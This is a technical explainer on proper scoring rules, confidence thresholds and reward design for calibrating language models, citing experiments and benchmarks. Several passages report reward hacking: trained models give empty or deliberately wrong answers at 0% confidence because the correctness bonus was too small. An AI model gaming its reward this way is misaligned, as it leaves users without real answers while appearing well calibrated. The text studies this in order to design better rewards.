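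Focusing on a few thresholds can make forecasts worse for users with nearby thresholds, as happened with Australian thunderstorm forecasts. Forecasters at the Bureau of Meteorology edit automated probabilities to fit an outlook with three categories, and the highest category starts at about 30%. They regularly capped forecasts at 29% to keep them in the middle category. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, found that the edited forecasts were better than the automated ones for users with thresholds from 30% to 53%, but worse for users with thresholds from 22% to 29%. A score restricted to thresholds of 30% and above would have reflected only the improvement.

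A developer can keep some incentive for honesty outside the range by mixing two rules. If nine-tenths of the weight is spread evenly from 0.90 to 0.99 and one-tenth evenly from 0 to 1, the honest report is again the single best one at every probability. The clinic still gets about 100 times the analyst's weight, so a small error around 50% adds about a hundredth as much expected loss as an equal error around 95%.

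## When does the choice of scoring rule change what a model learns?

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same optimum, which is to state the true probability. If a model can do this for every answer, and training gets it there, then log loss, the Brier score and a strictly proper rule skewed towards the clinic all produce the same confidences. Those confidences serve every deployer, and the choice of rule makes no difference because the threshold weights only set penalties for errors that the model doesn't make.

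A model close to the optimum is also fairly safe for deployers. A misstated confidence never raises a deployer's average loss by more than the size of the error. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) uses this to show that, under the Brier score, no deployer's average extra loss exceeds the square root of the model's excess score, which is the part of its expected score that true probabilities would have avoided. With an excess of 0.0001, no deployer loses more than an extra 0.01 per answer on average, whatever their threshold.

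The square root weakens this guarantee. If the true probability is 94% and the model states 96%, the clinic loses 0.01 on average, but the Brier score rises by only 0.0004. A model can therefore be very close to the best achievable Brier score and still make errors that matter to the clinic.

A model doesn't reach the shared optimum if it is too simple, has too little data or stops training too early. The weight affects which errors remain, and a change in the questions after training can expose them. Changing one parameter usually changes many confidences at once, and at the minimum its effects on the loss sum to zero. For each answer, the effect is (p−q)·w(p) times how much the parameter changes p. If every p equals q, each effect is zero under any weight. Otherwise the effects have to offset each other, and the model ends up with smaller errors where the weight is larger.

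### Two groups and one gap

Suppose a model's answers fall into two equally large groups, one right 60% of the time and the other 98%. The model can tell the groups apart, but it can only state confidences exactly 0.30 apart, although the true gap is 0.38. It states p for the first group and p + 0.30 for the second. The expected loss is lowest where

(p − 0.60)·w(p) + (p + 0.30 − 0.98)·w(p + 0.30) = 0.

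Under the Brier score both weights are 2, so p − 0.60 = 0.68 − p, which gives p = 0.64. The model outputs 0.64 and 0.94, each off by 0.04.

Under log loss the condition becomes

(p − 0.60)/(p(1−p)) = (0.68 − p)/((p + 0.30)(0.70 − p)),

which gives p ≈ 0.671. The weight is about 4.5 at 0.671 and 35.5 at 0.971, so the first group's error is about eight times the second's (0.071 against 0.009).

These are the average elementary threshold scores for two deployers (lower is better):

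| Threshold | Brier training (0.64 and 0.94) | Log-loss training (0.67 and 0.97) | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.1115 | 0.1365 | 0.1115 |
| 0.95 | 0.0395 | 0.0245 | 0.0245 |

After Brier training, the clinic doesn't use the 98% group because the model's confidence of 0.94 is below the clinic's threshold. After log-loss training, the deployer with a threshold of 0.65 uses the 60% group when it shouldn't. Deployers with thresholds between 0.64 and 0.67 do better with Brier training, those with thresholds between 0.94 and 0.97 do better with log loss, and all others make the same decisions either way.

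No setting of this model serves both deployers in the table. The clinic needs the higher confidence to be above 0.95, but that also raises the lower confidence above 0.65, the point at which the other deployer starts using the answer.

Each deployer could use past results to solve the problem in this example by picking a cutoff between the two stated numbers, since the model still separates the groups perfectly. The developer could also use past results to recalibrate both numbers. But recalibrating means fitting a small model. If a developer rescales a large network's confidences with one or two adjustable numbers, the scoring rule used to fit them matters, as it does in the example.

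### Scarce data and changed questions

Strictly proper scoring rules can agree even when there is little data. If a model has a separate confidence number for each group of answers, and nine of the ten answers in a group were right, every such rule sets that number to 90%. The rules disagree when one setting affects several groups, because chance variation in the data means a different value of the setting fits each group best, and the rules differ in how much weight they give each group.

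Adding data from only one class may not remove the disagreement between scoring rules. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, studied problems such as predicting loan defaults, where one class is scarce and the other can grow without limit. As it grows, the coefficients of their linear classifiers, apart from the intercept, approach finite limits. These limits are the same for log loss and many other rules, but for a family that includes boosting loss they depend on the rule. In numerical tests, the ranking of that family's members reversed when the priority changed from catching nearly every case to avoiding false alarms.

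A model that states every probability correctly remains correct when the mix of questions changes. But if a model has to compromise between groups, its confidences depend on the training mix, because each group's weight is multiplied by its share of the training answers. If the 98% group had made up only a tenth of the training answers in the example above, Brier training would have produced 0.61 and 0.91, and log-loss training 0.62 and 0.92. A clinic whose questions came mostly from the 98% group would then leave all of them to its staff under either rule. If the new questions are harder, so that the probabilities fall, the model will have learned the old probabilities under any rule.

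### How the output function changes the gradients

Training usually proceeds in small steps along the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with the model's output. A network's raw output z can be any number, and a fixed function turns it into a probability. The usual choice is the sigmoid, p = 1/(1+e^(−z)), whose slope is p(1−p). With y again 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the gradient with respect to z is

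(p − y)·w(p)·p(1−p).

For log loss, the last factor cancels the weight and leaves p − y. For the Brier score, it leaves 2(p − y)·p(1−p), which almost vanishes near 0 and 1. If the network produced the probability directly, the factor p(1−p) would be absent. These are the gradients for a wrong answer:

| Stated confidence | Log loss, sigmoid | Brier, sigmoid | Log loss, direct | Brier, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
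| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Under the Brier score with a sigmoid, the gradient that lowers confidence in a wrong answer is about 145 times weaker at 99.9% confidence than at 60%. The threshold weight is 2 at both confidence levels, so the weaker gradient is due entirely to the sigmoid. If training stops early, a model that started out overconfident may keep the errors that hurt the clinic most, even though the Brier score penalizes them in full.

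Buja and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule has a matching output function that reduces the gradient to p − y, up to a constant. This function is the sigmoid for log loss and a straight line for the Brier score. It also makes the loss convex in z, so a linear model can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. With a sigmoid, a Beta rule is convex only if a and b are both in the range from −1 to 0. That range includes log loss and boosting loss but excludes the Brier score and the rules a developer would tailor to a threshold.

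The output function doesn't change the penalty for a misstated confidence. If a network is flexible enough to produce the same confidences with either function, the choice affects how training reaches the minimum loss, but not which confidences achieve it. In a linear model, the choice also affects which confidences the model can produce.

### Experiments with tailored losses

Buja and colleagues expected tailoring to help mostly with simple models, such as linear ones, and tested this on an artificial problem devised by Hand and Vinciotti. They drew 4,000 points in a square, where a point's probability of belonging to the class of interest is its angle from one axis divided by 90 degrees. The points at 30% therefore lie on a line at 27 degrees, and those at 50% on a line at 45 degrees. Logistic regression can only draw parallel lines, so it cannot match both. With log loss, its 30% line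 was nearly parallel to the true 50% line. With a Beta rule whose average threshold was 0.3, its 30% line was close to the true one.

They then predicted diabetes from the medical records of 724 Pima Indian patients, splitting the records at random 400 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They fitted logistic regression on half of the splits and a linear model with a Beta rule, whose average threshold was 0.9, on the other half. At a threshold of 0.95, the Beta model had clearly lower losses than logistic regression. Its advantage was borderline at 0.90, and it did slightly worse at 0.50. The advantage doesn't depend on a lucky split, but because the splits reuse the same patients, the comparison doesn't show how well it would carry over to others.

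Choosing a better cutoff afterwards doesn't always repair a model trained on a general-purpose rule. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, prove this with an example that has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and a true probability equal to the sigmoid of 2x₁/x₂. A deployer with threshold c should say yes when

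x₁ > ½·ln(c/(1−c))·x₂.

For the analyst, this is x₁ > 0. For a deployer with c = 1/6, it is x₁ > −0.80·x₂, whose boundary is a tilted line. A linear model trained with log loss gives x₂ no weight because the data are symmetric, so its decision boundaries are all vertical lines. Changing the cutoff moves the line sideways but can't tilt it. Unlike in the two-group example, the model ranks the cases in the wrong order, and no rescaling of its confidences would help.

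Finocchiaro and colleagues ran this example with c = 1/6 and compared log loss with two losses built for that deployer: the class-weighted log loss discussed earlier, and a piecewise-linear loss that trains the model to output a decision instead of a probability. The figures are consistent with costs of 5 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, for which the lowest possible average loss is 0.300.

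| Training loss | Linear model, 500 samples | Linear model, 10,000 samples | Four-layer network, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.412 | 0.427 | 0.370 |
| Log loss, cutoff chosen afterwards | 0.395 | 0.391 | 0.331 |
| Class-weighted log loss | 0.364 | 0.313 | 0.317 |
| Piecewise-linear loss | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.303 |

The log-loss model with its chosen cutoff was limited mainly by its functional form. Twenty times as much data hardly helped, while a more flexible model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original model's loss and the best possible loss.

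Results on real data were less consistent. On German credit records, the better cost-specific loss beat log loss with a chosen cutoff by 0.054 with a linear model. The gap shrank to 0.012 with a network, but mostly because the cost-specific models got worse. On a diabetes survey with three classes, log loss with a chosen cutoff did best with a linear model trained on the larger sample (0.655, against 0.660 and 0.675).

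With a network, log loss on the diabetes data rose to 0.754, while the piecewise-linear loss reached 0.652. Unsuccessful training probably explains the rise. A lack of capacity can't, because the log-loss network did worse even on its own training data than the linear model had (0.752 against 0.668). Its accuracy also barely varied between runs, and choosing a cutoff changed nothing, which suggests that it gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

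The loss that gave the best results in the artificial example leaves no confidence that anyone but the deployer can use, because an analyst can't recover a probability from a decision made for a deployer with c = 1/6. Finocchiaro and colleagues accept that general-purpose losses are better when costs are unknown or differ between users.

### Training for one known threshold

A developer with only one deployer could try to train directly on that deployer's elementary threshold score. But that score changes only when a confidence crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero for almost every answer and provides no training signal.

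Spreading the weight over a narrow band, such as 0.94 to 0.96, gives a gradient only for answers whose confidence is currently inside the band. If the model's confidences were evenly spread, that would be 200 of 10,000 answers. A smooth but strongly skewed rule gives very small gradients for answers far from where its weight is concentrated. With the Beta rule for a = 19 and b = 1, whose average threshold matches the clinic's, an answer at 50% has a gradient about 14,000 times smaller than under a Brier score with the same total weight.

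Even with perfect optimisation, a scoring rule with a narrow weight wastes data. Suppose one group of answers is right 50% of the time and another 95%, and the model already has the correct gap between them in log-odds, so it only has to learn the overall level from 100 answers in each group. Under a rule with weight only near 0.95, the model learns from the second group alone, and its confidence for that group is typically off by about 2.2 percentage points. Under log loss, it learns from both groups and is off by about 0.9 points, and the Brier score is almost as accurate. A rule that also counts errors around 50% is therefore better for the clinic if the assumed gap is right. If the gap is wrong, as in the earlier example, the answers from the first group bias the confidence the clinic uses.

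Log loss does slightly better than the Brier score here because it weights errors by the inverse of the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome, q(1−q). According to Buja and colleagues, the Brier score treats outcomes with probabilities near 0 or 1 as less reliable than they are, while boosting loss treats them as more reliable. They call log loss the efficient choice when the model is accurate.

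A similar trade-off appears in decisions with a continuous range of options, such as how much stock to order. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub and Lam, 2023) compares fitting a model by maximum likelihood, which for right-or-wrong outcomes means log loss, with fitting it directly to the cost of the resulting decisions. With enough data, maximum likelihood leads to better decisions if the model can represent the true distribution, and direct fitting does if it can't. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximum likelihood can keep its advantage when the model is slightly wrong. These theorems don't directly cover yes-or-no decisions.

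Sharma tested the same question for thresholds, using three populations of deployers with average thresholds of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Sharma trained logistic models on 1,500 simulated cases, in 20 repetitions, and measured the average extra loss from acting on the models' predictions instead of the true probabilities, in the population that fared worst.

| Training loss | Model can represent the truth | Model can't |
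|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.00027 | 0.0177 |
| Brier score | 0.00032 | 0.0170 |
| Weight averaged over the three populations | 0.00032 | 0.0170 |
| Weight with the best worst-case guarantee | 0.00030 | 0.0170 |

Log loss did better with the right kind of model, though by too little to be sure of, and clearly worse with the wrong kind. Using the wrong kind of model raised the extra loss more than fiftyfold, whereas switching rules changed it by about 4%. Sharma had designed the last rule to minimise the largest possible ratio of deployers' extra loss to the training objective's excess. Its guarantee was 30% better than the Brier score's, but it performed no better with the wrong kind of model. The guarantee covers every conceivable pattern of errors, and a particular model makes only some of them.

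In a related study, *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) trained models to predict how well another system would score on each case. Predicting the logarithmic score first and converting the result often gave better predictions of the quadratic score. The scoring rule here is the quantity being predicted, not the training loss, so the result is only a reason not to assume that the target measure is always the best one to train on.

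The mixture of a narrow and a broad weight described earlier can also serve as a training loss. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) applies the idea to forecasts of quantities, using one adjustable number to set the emphasis on the restricted part. Buja and colleagues suggest trying several widths for a tailored weight and keeping the one with the lowest elementary threshold score on held-out data. The developer then selects the model by its score at the clinic's threshold, while many more answers contribute to its training.

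## What happens when language models are trained under different weightings?

A language model produces an answer as well as a confidence, so a training objective can also change which questions the model gets right. Developers usually train both by reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Higher rewards are better, unlike the losses used so far.

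### Rewards for a single deployer

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. It suits a deployer with a threshold of 0, who uses every answer and loses nothing on the wrong ones. An answer with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why confident falsehoods persist through later training, just as students bluff in exams that don't penalize wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives a little.

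A penalty for wrong answers raises the threshold. A penalty of c/(1−c), as in the payoffs behind the Behavioral Alignment Score, suits a deployer with threshold c. It is 1/9 for the brainstormer, 1 for the analyst and 19 for the clinic. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on the factual questions of SimpleQA. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gives 4.6 more right answers but 56 more wrong ones, so a penalty of only 0.08 per wrong answer cancels its advantage. For someone who uses every answer a model gives, o4-mini is better only if their threshold is below about 8%. Even the brainstormer does better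 with GPT-5-mini, scoring 0.137 points per question against 0.121 with o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. One model could then suit every deployer by declining more often when the penalty is higher. Without a stated penalty, no imperfect model is best for everyone. In 2026 they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models declined more as the penalty rose, but not enough. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so deployers with thresholds of 75% and 90% would have done better to ignore the models.

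The same experiment shows how grading by accuracy can discourage developers from using a useful safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. With no penalty stated, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28, but lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Some current benchmarks do have a fixed penalty. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which makes it a score for the analyst. Gemini 4 Carbon led in late 2026 with 54 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The published figures imply roughly these scores per hundred questions for deployers who use every answer given:

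| Model | Right | Wrong | Brainstormer | Analyst | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 58 | 54 | −30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 66 | 46 | −350 |

Fable 5.1 is better for thresholds below about one third, and Carbon is better above that. The clinic should use neither unless it has a confidence number that separates the safest answers from the rest.

Newer models can decline more often without losing accuracy. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when GPT-6 Astra did not give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

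Training a model on one deployer's reward does little to make its confidence useful to other deployers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at the analyst's 50%. They then told the model never to decline and asked for its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.31, little better than the 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Their explanation is that the reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right exceeds 50%.

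Wu and colleagues, whose bounded payoffs lead to the Brier score, first tried to cover every deployer by stating a random threshold with each training question and applying the matching penalty. But the stated threshold hardly affected how often the model declined to answer, and it declined too often even at a threshold of 0. They blame noisy training, and the penalties may also have contributed, since one question in a hundred had a penalty of 99 or more. They then had the model state a confidence instead, and averaged the payoffs over all thresholds.

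### The bonus for a right answer

Multiplying the earlier formula for net benefit by 1−c gives the average payoff of a deployer who gains 1−c from using a right answer, loses c from using a wrong one and gets nothing from leaving an answer unused:

usefulness at c = (1−c) × accuracy − R(c),

where R(c) is again the average elementary threshold score. In the earlier comparisons, the share of right answers was fixed. Here, training can change it, so a better R(c) no longer guarantees a more useful model.

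A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence has an elementary threshold score of zero at every threshold. It therefore gets a perfect result from every proper scoring rule, even though its usefulness is zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also has no calibration error. For the brainstormer, an idea with an honestly stated 30% chance has an expected elementary threshold score of 0.07 and a usefulness of 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.20. A deliberately bad idea at 0% confidence has zero for both, and the scoring rule ranks it higher because its loss is lower.

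Weighting the identity by w(c) and adding up over thresholds shows how to correct this. The deployers' total usefulness is

λ × accuracy − average scoring-rule loss, where λ = ∫ (1−c)·w(c) dc, from c = 0 to 1.

A developer who wants to reward usefulness should therefore add a bonus of λ for a right answer, where λ is the integral and equals S(0,1), the loss for a right answer at zero confidence. With this bonus, right and wrong answers at 0% confidence both earn nothing, which makes sense because nobody uses an answer given at 0% confidence.

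If the bonus is any smaller, the model can sometimes get a higher reward by making its answer worse. Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus must be at least as large as S(p,1) − S(p,0) for every p, and this difference is greatest at p = 0. A larger bonus does no harm and amounts to giving extra weight to deployers with a threshold of 0.

| Scoring rule | Threshold weight | Smallest sufficient bonus |
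|---|---|---|
| Rule skewed towards the clinic | 6c² | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 2 | 1 |
| Behavioral Alignment Score | 1/(1−c) | 1 |
| Log loss clipped at 1% and 99% | 1/(c(1−c)) between the limits | 4.6 |
| Log loss | 1/(c(1−c)) | infinite |

Log loss needs an infinite bonus because of its weight near a threshold of 0, not because its penalty for confident errors is unlimited. The Behavioral Alignment Score also has an unlimited penalty, but it needs a bonus of only 1, which its reward already includes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* recommends bounded scoring rules, which is stricter than necessary. A developer can put as much weight as they like on clinics without rewarding deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues prove that this holds for any reward built by averaging deployers' payoffs in this way.

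The weights also affect how much a model gains from improving an answer. If it states its true probability q and the bonus is exactly λ, its expected reward rises with q at a rate of

∫ w(c) dc, from c = 0 to q,

which is the total weight of the deployers who use the answer. These are the rates when each reward is scaled so that a certain right answer earns 1:

| True probability | Right answers only | Brier score | Log loss clipped at 1% and 99% | Behavioral Alignment Score |
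|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

A reward weighted towards clinics gives a model little reward for raising an answer's chance of being correct from 10% to 20%, because no clinic would use an answer at either level. This could matter early in training, when most answers to hard questions are wrong.

### Brier and log rewards in practice

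Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For many of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. The reward was 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier score. On test questions with all the evidence present, accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for right answers, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46, and accuracy was slightly higher.

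Another run used the Brier score without the bonus, starting from the model already trained to answer correctly. The model's accuracy fell to zero, but its Brier score was perfect because it gave empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence.

Rewarding Doubt (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) uses clipped log loss as the reward and likewise has no bonus. Damani and colleagues report that its developers preserved accuracy by applying the reward only to the text where the model assesses its answer and states its confidence. Training then can't reward the model for choosing a worse answer. When Damani and colleagues did this with the Brier score, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the gap was 0.08.

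Log loss with a bonus of 1 is riskier. The expected reward for an honest attempt is

q + q·ln q + (1−q)·ln(1−q),

which is positive only if q is above about 65%. Below that, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns more. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. It may also give an invalid answer at 0% confidence. The model trained with log loss did so nearly every time and had an accuracy of zero, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time.

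On HotpotQA, log loss with the same bonus caused no such collapse. Accuracy was 59.5% and the gap was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score. But these test questions came with all the evidence, so they could not show whether the model had learned to give up when evidence was missing.

Tan and colleagues did find this when they trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on a similar version of HotpotQA. Their results show accuracy by difficulty, which depends on whether the question lost any relevant sources:

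| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Brier score, bonus 1 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Twice the Brier score, bonus 1 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Log loss, bonus 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Log loss, bonus 5.3 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Doubling the Brier score without doubling the bonus makes it worthwhile to give up on answers with less than a 50% chance of being correct, and the losses were proportionally largest on the hard questions. A bonus of 5.3 removes the incentive to give up on any answer with more than a 1 in 203 chance of being correct, which in practice prevented the problem. Clipping confidence at that level would remove the incentive for the remaining answers. Tan and colleagues note that Shuford and colleagues had already described a truncated logarithmic rule in 1966.

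The bonus condition shows when giving up would earn more reward, but it doesn't predict when a model will learn to do it. On the DeepMath set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero under both rewards whose bonus was too small. On another set, BigMath, log loss with a bonus of 1 lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points at every difficulty, even though the model normally got only 32% of the hard problems right. Perhaps the model rarely tried giving up during training, so it was rarely rewarded for doing so.

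Keeping the answers fixed gives a cleaner comparison of the weights. Damani and colleagues took answers from a model trained only to be right, then trained two 7B predictors to estimate whether each answer was correct, one with log loss and one with the Brier score. On familiar questions, the predictors had the same Brier score, 0.22 on HotpotQA and 0.15 on mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, the one trained with log loss was better after training on HotpotQA (0.27 against 0.32) but worse after training on mathematics (0.34 against 0.28). These results fit the fact that strictly proper rules share an optimum, which a large predictor can get close to on familiar questions. The shared optimum gives no general reason to expect better confidence from either rule on unfamiliar questions.

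### Uniform and end-heavy weights

Wu and colleagues compared two weightings directly, by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. One reward spread decisions evenly over thresholds, which gives the Brier score with a bonus of 1. The other made the number of decisions proportional to 1/(c(1−c)), which puts most of them near 0 and 1. That gives clipped log loss with exactly the bonus it needs. The tests were the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025:

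| Measure | 2024, uniform | 2024, end-heavy | 2025, uniform | 2025, end-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Ranking of right above wrong answers | 0.955 | 0.894 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| Gain in right answers per wrong one | 1.153 | 1.320 | 1.097 | 1.352 |
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 70.1% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

Both weightings did much better than training only for right answers, which gave calibration errors of 0.223 and 0.301. The uniform weighting gave better calibration and ranking in both years, while the end-heavy weighting had the larger gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that end-heavy weights suppress false answers most strongly for deployers with strict thresholds.

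But the gain doesn't measure what strict deployers get. It compares the right answers used per wrong one, averaged over evenly spread thresholds, with the same ratio when every answer is used, and then takes the logarithm. With evenly spread thresholds, a fraction p of deployers use an answer at confidence p. The gain therefore reduces to

ln(average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers).

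In 2024 the ratio inside the logarithm was about 3.2 for the uniform weighting and 3.7 for the end-heavy one. But the uniform model also got more problems right, so its deployers used more right answers per wrong one, 9.8 against 8.8. In 2025 the end-heavy model was ahead, 6.8 against 4.9. The gain also doesn't encourage honesty, because a model can often raise it by stating 0% for every doubtful answer, which would deprive the brainstormer of most of the useful ideas.

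It is also unclear whether the weights caused the differences. Wu and colleagues trained the uniform version with one algorithm, PPO, and the end-heavy version with another, GRPO, because GRPO was more stable for that reward. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the end-heavy model had the worse log loss (0.722 against 0.527), although its reward was a form of log loss. Clipping in the reward may partly explain this result.

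PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward using squared error, so the critic's weights are uniform too. On BeyondAIME, using the critic's prediction as the confidence also gave a larger gain than the end-heavy model, 1.202 compared with 1.097. The two weightings hardly differed at the analyst's threshold, where the stated confidence led to the right decision on 78.2% of answers with uniform weights and 77.1% with end-heavy ones.

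A weaker model with better confidence estimates can be less useful than a stronger model with worse ones. On the same problems, the small uniform model had a better Brier score than GPT-5 (0.161 against 0.208) and led the analyst to the right decision more often (78.2% against 71.8%). But GPT-5 solved 68.0% of the problems, and the uniform model only 39.5%. By the usefulness identity, GPT-5's usefulness to the analyst was 0.5 × 0.680 − 0.5 × 0.282 = 0.199 per problem, more than twice the uniform model's 0.089.

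The training only partly carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the uniform model got 5.8% of questions right and had a Brier score of 0.341. That was far better than the original model's 0.762, but worse than the score of about 0.055 it would have gotten by stating 5.8% confidence every time.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Tan and colleagues varied the weights more gradually, using two families of rewards with an adjustable number k. All the rewards include a sufficient bonus.

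| Reward | Threshold weight proportional to | Clinic's weight divided by the brainstormer's |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, k = 1,000 | 1/(1+1000c) | 0.11 |
| Overconfidence, k = 4 | 1/(1+4c) | 0.29 |
| Overconfidence, k = 1 | 1/(1+c) | 0.56 |
| Brier score | constant | 1 |
| Underconfidence, k = 1 | 1/(1+(1−c)) | 1.8 |
| Underconfidence, k = 4 | 1/(1+4(1−c)) | 3.8 |
| Behavioral Alignment Score | 1/(1−c) | 18 |

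As k grows, the overconfidence family approaches a reward for correctness alone, which puts all its weight at a threshold of 0. The underconfidence family approaches the Behavioral Alignment Score, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log Hybrid.

The names refer to which kind of error is penalized less. If the weight falls as the threshold rises, overstating confidence by ten points adds less expected loss than understating it by ten. All of these rewards except the one for right answers alone are strictly proper, so the difference matters only for a model that can't avoid such errors.

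Tan and colleagues measured bias as accuracy minus average confidence, using Qwen 2.5 3B on four datasets and two other small models on one or two. As predicted, overconfidence generally shrank as the weight moved towards high thresholds. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many answers were in an invalid format. On BigMath, the reward for right answers alone produced the most overconfidence and k = 1,000 slightly less, while the Brier score and the Behavioral Alignment Score both gave good calibration. So on that dataset, moving weight away from very low thresholds reduced overconfidence a lot, but giving the clinic 18 times the brainstormer's weight instead of an equal weight made little visible difference.

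Training with the Behavioral Alignment Score may have reduced accuracy, though. When Qwen 2.5 3B was trained on DeepMath, its accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems was 51%, 38% and 40% with the Brier score, but only 33%, 23% and 29% with the Behavioral Alignment Score. The reward may have given too little encouragement for improving unlikely answers, but unstable training could also explain the gap. On the other three datasets, the difference was about two percentage points or less.

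Average bias is a poor guide to how well a model serves any particular deployer. Suppose a model states 96% confidence for answers that are right 80% of the time, and 40% for an equal number that are right 56% of the time. The 16-point errors cancel, so the average bias is zero. But the clinic uses the 80% answers and loses an average of 0.15 on each, while the analyst doesn't use the 56% answers and misses an average gain of 0.06 on each. A model could also become more cautious on average by lowering only its confidences around 30%, which wouldn't help the clinic. The other measures Tan and colleagues used, such as accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score, don't isolate the thresholds around 0.95 either.

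Wu and colleagues come closer by plotting the right and wrong answers that deployers would use at each threshold. With uniform weights, the fraction of these answers that were right almost always exceeded the threshold. But that fraction is an average, like the 95% accuracy target discussed at the start, so it can hide answers that the clinic shouldn't use.

The models trained in these experiments were all small, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might get closer to the true probabilities, which would make the choice of weighting matter less. They might also be better at discovering that deliberate errors increase the reward when the bonus is too small. Damani and colleagues expect this danger to depend on both model size and the questions. Separating these effects would require training the same large model with the same algorithm under several weightings, then comparing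 the average elementary threshold scores and accuracy at each threshold.

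## How does a Murphy diagram show whether one model is better for everyone?

A Murphy diagram plots each model's average elementary threshold score against the threshold c, and lower scores are better. Comparing the curves shows at which thresholds deployers gain or lose when a developer replaces one model with another. An average Brier score or log loss can't show this, because it adds up the losses of deployers with different thresholds. For now, we assume the models give the same answers and differ only in their confidences.

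### Drawing the curve

1. Fix a threshold c.
2. Give each answer its elementary threshold score at c.
3. Average the scores over all answers. Call the result R(c).
4. Repeat for other thresholds and plot R(c) against c.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

R(c) = c × (share of answers wrong and used) + (1−c) × (share right and unused).

The two shares change only when c passes a confidence that the model has actually stated, so the curve is a straight line between neighbouring stated confidences. At a stated confidence v, deployers stop using the answers in that group, and the curve jumps by

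(share of answers given confidence v) × (share of those that are right − v).

The curve jumps up where the model understated its chance of being right and jumps down where it overstated that chance. If the model is exactly calibrated on the sample, the curve has no jumps.

Because the curves consist of straight pieces, a finite number of checks is enough to tell whether one is ever above the other. Ehm and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the average scores at and just below every confidence that either model has stated. Outside the range of these confidences, both models lead to the same decisions. If each model states only eight different values, there are at most 32 comparisons.

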